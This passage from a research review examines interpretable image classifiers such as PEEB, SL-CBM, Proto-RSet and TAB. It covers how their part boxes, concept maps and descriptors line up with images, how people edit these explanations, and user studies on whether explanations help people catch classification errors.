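That reading is reasonable, but the result is also consistent with the box having no effect on the score. The nape box is the clearest example of one that could mislead a user. It missed the marked point in 68.66% of correct identifications and 64.79% of incorrect ones, while beak boxes missed only about 3% of the time and throat boxes about a quarter of the time. Near and distant misses count the same, so some nape boxes may be only slightly off. Even so, a user who sees a high nape score will usually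 see it beside a box that misses the marked point.

PEEB is also more accurate when the bird is larger in the frame. On iNaturalist, its accuracy rose from 25.74% to 35.32% when the researchers kept only birds with a box larger than 100 by 100 pixels, and to 42.55% above 200 by 200. CLIP's accuracy rose less, from 16.36% to 22.88%. The researchers had excluded small birds from PEEB's pre-training, which may explain part of its trouble with them.

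Concept bottlenecks have a similar problem with location. In *SL-CBM*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models find a concept in the right region of the image. They used RIVAL-10, a dataset of ten everyday classes in which people have outlined attributes such as horns and tails. They also built a model, SL-CBM, that scores every concept at every position in the image. This produces a map for each concept, which the model uses to compute its concept scores.

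SL-CBM chose the right class 99.11% of the time and got 90.16% of the concepts right. But its concept maps overlapped little with the outlined regions, with an average intersection over union of 16.21% on a version of the measure that also accounts for classification accuracy. The best rival scored 17.13%, and two versions of an older design scored 4.65% and 6.16%. The researchers had to make the rivals' maps afterward with GradCAM, which may partly explain those low scores. SL-CBM produces its maps as part of its own computation, but it still did no better than the best rival. A model can evidently predict the right class and concepts even when its maps mostly highlight the wrong parts of the image.

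SL-CBM scored 83.7% on concepts and 60.9% on species on CUB-200. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, which should help any model that uses its concepts as intended. This reduced SL-CBM's errors but made the two models it was compared with worse.

### Comparison with newer models

The PEEB paper includes a result for GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that answers questions about images in ordinary language. With the help of PEEB's descriptors, it scored 69.40% on CUB-200. Large vision-language models have improved greatly since then, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest. It is also hard to interpret, because Pham and colleagues describe the prompt in two different ways. In the main text, they say it contained the descriptors of all 200 species, but according to the caption of the prompt printed in the appendix, it contained the descriptors associated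 with the bird in the photograph. If the caption is right, GPT-4V could have inferred many of the answers without using the image.

*Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures. The best specialised classifier it cites reaches 93.10% on CUB-200 and 97.30% on Stanford Dogs. A simple classifier trained on a vision-language model's image embeddings reached 91.65% and 90.50%. LLaVA-1.5, a small model finetuned to name the species or breed, reached 85.60% and 86.49%. PEEB's 88.80% on birds is no longer close to the best, but it is still respectable for a model whose descriptions users can edit.

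Yu and colleagues also asked models about the parts of birds, which is close to what PEEB's descriptors require. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the right throat colour 70.71% of the time and the right nape colour 61.55%, but the right tail shape only 23.48%. InternVL3, an open model, scored 52.77% on throat colour. Companies have released stronger models since, so these scores probably understate what the best models can do now.

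Names still strongly influence some of these models. When Yu and colleagues added a sentence suggesting the wrong species to the prompt, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on true-or-false questions about CUB-200 fell from 71.49% to 28.69%, well below chance.

Atabuzzaman, Zhang and Thomas (2025), in *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models*, tested how well such models identify species from descriptions alone. They showed each model a photograph and descriptions of all 200 species, and asked it to pick the best match. GPT-4o scored 70.50% when the descriptions included species names and 35.00% when they did not. The score of OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons at length before answering, fell less, from 67.20% to 48.50%.

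The test used only 1,000 photographs, and another model had written the descriptions from sample images of each species, whereas GPT-4 wrote PEEB's without seeing any images. The 48.50% is far above PEEB's strict score of 17.90%, but o4-mini's training data probably included these species. Unlike PEEB, a model with such training may also infer a species' name from its description and use the name to answer. Removing names from the prompt therefore does not guarantee that the model relies on the description alone.

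## What happens when people read and edit the explanation

Many of the phrases that PEEB displays are false. Pham and colleagues checked GPT-4's descriptors for 20 CUB-200 species by hand. Every species had descriptors with at least one factual error, and the average error rate was 45%, or about five of the twelve phrases for each species. The error rate was highest for the back and wings, at 60% each, and lowest for the legs, at 20%.

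PEEB can still identify birds with this text because it learned to match each species with whatever phrases GPT-4 wrote, whether or not they were accurate. The errors do the most harm to people who read the explanation or try to correct it.

### Correcting PEEB's descriptors

To see whether better text would raise accuracy, the researchers collected descriptions of 183 of the species from All About Birds. They gave GPT-4 each description along with the original descriptors and asked it to correct any mistakes. Where All About Birds did not cover a part, they told GPT-4 to use its own knowledge, so some errors probably remained.

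Replacing all the old descriptors with the revised ones did not improve accuracy, though Pham and colleagues give no figure for this test. They blame the false text in the training data. PEEB had learned phrases such as "creamy white" from birds of other colours, and correcting the descriptors afterwards did not change what it had learned.

A user who saw "soft, creamy white" next to a Blue Bunting's blue belly would naturally change it to "pure blue". That edit could lower the correct species' score, because PEEB has learned to match this bird's belly with the original phrase. An edit works as intended only where PEEB links a phrase to the same visual features a reader would, and users can't tell from the part scores where it does.

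The researchers then looked for revised descriptors that PEEB responded to correctly, and replaced descriptors for only 17 species. Accuracy on those species rose by an average of 10.80 points. Accuracy on all of CUB-200 rose from 64.33% to 65.14%, which is about 47 more test photographs classified correctly. If all 200 classes were the same size, the gain in those 17 would have raised overall accuracy by 0.92 points. The actual gain was 0.81, perhaps because the classes differ in size or because PEEB began to mistake a few photographs of other species for the revised ones.

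Pham and colleagues take this as a hint that correcting every class could improve accuracy significantly. But they chose the 17 species because the new text worked well with PEEB, and they do not explain how they judged this. If they used the test photographs, users should expect a gain smaller than 10.80 points. They also suggest training PEEB on accurate descriptors from the start, which is more promising because PEEB could then learn the ordinary meanings of the phrases. This would require checking about 130,000 descriptors, which they considered too expensive.

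Without such training, people can only find out whether an edit works by testing it on labelled photographs of the species. They can't do that when adding a species that has no photographs yet, which is one of the uses Pham and colleagues propose. Their paper also has no user study. Its evidence that edits can help comes from the Eastern Bluebird photograph and these 17 species, and the researchers and GPT-4 made all the edits.

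### Correcting prototypes and concepts

Other classifiers with built-in explanations let people correct different things. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish, Rudin and colleagues, CVPR 2025) introduced Proto-RSet, which lets a user remove a part prototype from a ProtoPNet or require the model to use it.

The simplest way to remove a prototype is to set its weight to zero, but this costs accuracy. Proto-RSet keeps the image network and the prototypes fixed and works out which sets of final-layer weights would do almost as well as the best set, *w*\*. Near *w*\*, the loss is approximately

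ℓ(*w*) ≈ ℓ(*w*\*) + ½ (*w* − *w*\*)<sup>T</sup> *H* (*w* − *w*\*)

where the matrix *H* records how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The weights that keep the loss under a chosen limit form an ellipsoid, which is a stretched sphere. Fixing one prototype's weight at zero cuts a flat slice through the ellipsoid, and every point in the slice is an acceptable model that manages without that prototype. If the cut misses the ellipsoid, no such model exists, and the program warns the user.

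For a user study, Donnelly and colleagues added coloured squares to the CUB-200 training photographs of 100 species, with a different colour for each species, and trained a ProtoPNet on the result. They asked 31 people from a crowdsourcing site to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. On average, participants removed 80.8 prototypes in 33.6 minutes, including 2.1 minutes of computation. Accuracy on held-out images fell by 0.5 points, compared with 6.4 points when the researchers set the weights of the same prototypes to zero. ProtoPDebug, an older method that retrains the network, needed 93.7 minutes of computation, and its effect on accuracy varied widely.

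Coloured squares are easy to spot, so this study does not show that people could find a wing prototype that responds to something other than the wing. The researchers also tried Proto-RSet on a skin-lesion classifier with 21 prototypes. They picked out ten that responded to areas outside the lesion or duplicated others. When they removed nine of these, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. The program warned against removing the tenth, and accuracy fell to 57.9% when they removed it anyway. Such a warning means that the model can't fit its training data well without the prototype. The prototype may still make no medical sense, as was apparently the case here.

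Hu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models*, went back to the training data. Their method, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, lets a user correct the concept labels on training images, remove a concept or delete images. Users of an ordinary concept bottleneck can already overrule a wrong concept score for a single photograph, but the model will make the same mistake on the next one. Hu and colleagues change the model itself by estimating the weights that retraining would have produced:

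new weights ≈ old weights − *H*<sup>−1</sup> (gradient with corrected labels − gradient with original labels)

The gradient measures how the loss changes as each weight changes, and *H* has the same role as before. The program first updates the part of the model that scores concepts, then the part that predicts a class from those scores.

On CUB-200, correcting labels this way took 0.65 minutes, compared with 85.56 for retraining. The edited model scored 0.7963 on F1, a measure that balances false alarms against misses, and the retrained one scored 0.7971. But Hu and colleagues made the corrections artificially, by picking 3% of the images at random and changing one random concept label in each. Their results show that the method closely matches retraining, which is useful only if people supply good corrections.

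PEEB's trouble with "creamy white" also began with false labels in its training data. Correcting those labels would address the cause, which users cannot do by editing descriptors after training. But Hu and colleagues tested their method only on models with a fixed list of concepts, so it would need to be adapted to PEEB's free text.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

An explanation could help people decide when to trust a classifier even if nobody edits it. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) tested this in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, using two classifiers that compare patches of the input with patches of training photographs. The classifiers use these comparisons to compute their predictions, whereas the nearest images in the group's 2021 heatmap study were not part of the computation.

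Both classifiers first find the 50 training photographs most similar to the input as a whole. They then divide each photograph into a grid of 49 patches and re-rank the 50 candidates using only five pairs of matching patches for each, such as the head in the input and the head in the candidate. They predict the most common class among the top 20.

The classifiers differ in how they choose the five pairs. CHM-Corr uses a separate network to find the counterpart of each input patch, keeps the input patches that seem most important, and adds up the similarities of the five best pairs. EMD-Corr compares all 2,401 possible pairs and picks five by calculating how to turn one set of patches into the other with the least total change. The user sees up to five training photographs of the predicted class, with boxes marking the matching patches. These boxes explain the re-ranking but not how the first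 50 photographs were chosen.

CHM-Corr's accuracy on CUB-200 fell from 83.27% to 81.54% when the researchers made it use five named body parts instead of its usual patches. With 15 parts, it reached only 82.27%. PEEB may also lose some accuracy by scoring parts that people can name.

The user study had 709 lay participants, about 60 for each method on each dataset, all of whom had passed a short qualifying test. Each saw 30 photographs with the classifier's label and confidence score, and judged whether each label was right. Half of the labels were right. The comparison group used ResNet-50, a standard network that gives no explanation. Other groups saw the nearest images from a classifier that compares whole photographs, or the output of CHM-Corr and EMD-Corr with the boxes hidden.

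| Participants' mean accuracy | ImageNet | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 81.56% | 65.50% |
| Nearest whole images | 75.76% | 64.75% |
| EMD-Corr | 78.87% | 67.64% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 77.72% | 64.12% |
| CHM-Corr | 77.23% | 69.72% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 77.56% | 65.72% |

On birds, CHM-Corr users did four points better with the boxes than without them, a statistically significant difference. On ImageNet, where most people already know the objects, the boxes made no significant difference, and the people who saw no explanation did best. Each classifier's users saw different photographs and different mistakes, so some of the differences between classifiers may come from the images.

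The advantage on birds came from users catching errors. CHM-Corr users rejected 53.45% of the wrong labels, compared with 41.22% for ResNet-50 users and 33.22% for people who saw the nearest whole images. In one case, the classifiers behind both kinds of explanation mistook a phoebe for an Olive-sided Flycatcher. All three CHM-Corr users rejected the label, and all four people who saw the nearest whole images accepted it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that CHM-Corr users caught more errors because CHM-Corr shows more varied photographs and because people lose confidence when they see it matching patches of background.

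That suspicion also made CHM-Corr users reject more correct labels. They accepted 85.99% of them, while ResNet-50 users accepted 89.87%. Half the labels in the study were wrong, which favours a method that makes people more suspicious. In normal use, both classifiers are right more than 80% of the time on CUB-200. If people accepted and rejected labels at the same rates there, CHM-Corr users would be right about 81% of the time and ResNet-50 users about 83%. Both groups would be right more often if they accepted every label.

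The researchers also had the classifier handle the images it was confident about and people judge the rest. This worked best with ResNet-50, which came with no explanation and reached 88.63% accuracy on ImageNet and 87.45% on birds. CHM-Corr reached 87.89% and 86.25%, although the explanations had made people better at spotting errors on birds.

### Letting people steer the classifier

People may need to do more than look at an explanation. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always...*, added controls to CHM-Corr. A user could choose which of the 49 patches the classifier should compare, see its new answer and explanation, and try again. In one example, CHM-Corr had labelled a Cardinal as a Summer Tanager using only patches of the bird's body. When the user added the beak, the answer changed to Cardinal.

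The 18 participants were machine-learning experts, mostly graduate students, who made 1,400 decisions about CUB-200 photographs. As before, the original label was right half the time. People judged it correctly 72.68% of the time when they saw static explanations and 73.57% of the time when they could steer the classifier (*p* = 0.749). Steering did not help people catch errors either. Those who could steer rejected 59.39% of wrong labels, compared with 60.13% for the static group.

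The study was small and results varied a lot between sessions, so the true effect of steering could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about five points to a gain of six. The task also limited how much steering could help, because participants could only accept or reject the original label, even if they had steered the classifier to the right species.

The results for the steering group depended on how the classifier responded:

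| Original label | After steering | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Stayed the same | 90.80% |
| Right | Changed | 75.21% |
| Wrong | Stayed the same | 52.55% |
| Wrong | Changed to other wrong labels | 62.11% |
| Wrong | Became right | 65.43% |

People seem to have taken a stable answer as a sign that it was right. This helped when the classifier was right but misled them when it kept making the same mistake. Even when steering produced the right species, they accepted the original wrong label about a third of the time. Sometimes no choice of patches could have produced the right label, because the right species was not among the 50 photographs CHM-Corr had retrieved. The classifier gave one Chipping Sparrow four wrong sparrow labels in a row.

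Pham and colleagues cite this study when they suggest that letting people edit PEEB's part boxes might improve the combined accuracy of people and the classifier. The study offers little support for this, and moving a box in the current PEEB would not change its answer.

### An attention map that controls the output

*TAB* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a model in which editing the displayed map does change the output. The model compares two photographs and writes a caption describing what changed, such as an object that disappeared. The researchers presented it at ICCV, another computer vision conference, in 2025.

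Transformers use attention weights to set how much each patch contributes to the next layer. An ordinary transformer has many layers, each with many sets of these weights, called heads, and connections that bypass them. Blocking a patch in one head may therefore have no effect, because the information can get through other heads or the bypass connections. The TAB layer has no bypass and only one head, which gives one attention map per photograph. It multiplies the information passing through it by the total attention on the patches. If that total is zero, no visual information reaches the part of the model that writes the caption.

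During training, the researchers also trained the layer to attend to the changed object. For each pair of photographs with a change, they assigned 1 to the patch that best covered a human-drawn box around that object and 0 to all the others. If nothing had changed, every patch got 0.

They then edited the trained model's maps. On a set of real photographs with objects digitally removed, the unedited model recognised 99.93% of the changes. When they set every value in the map to zero, it always reported no change. They made the same edit to a model with ordinary attention, trained with the same target maps, and it still recognised 99.97% of the changes. TAB's map therefore controls the caption in a way that an ordinary attention map does not.

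In a second experiment, they supplied the correct map whenever the caption was wrong. The model then distinguished changed from unchanged pairs perfectly, but the map alone is enough to do this, because it is all zeros when nothing has changed and contains a 1 when something has. The more informative result is that the model named the right object 91.49% of the time, up from 88.92%. Even with its attention on the right patch, it got the name wrong in about three quarters of the cases it had missed before.

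The edits came from the dataset's annotations, so the experiment did not test whether a person could find and fix a bad map. Someone correcting a map by hand would first have to work out what had changed, and would then no longer need the caption. TAB's map shares a limitation with PEEB's boxes, because the embedding of a highlighted patch can include details from elsewhere in either photograph.
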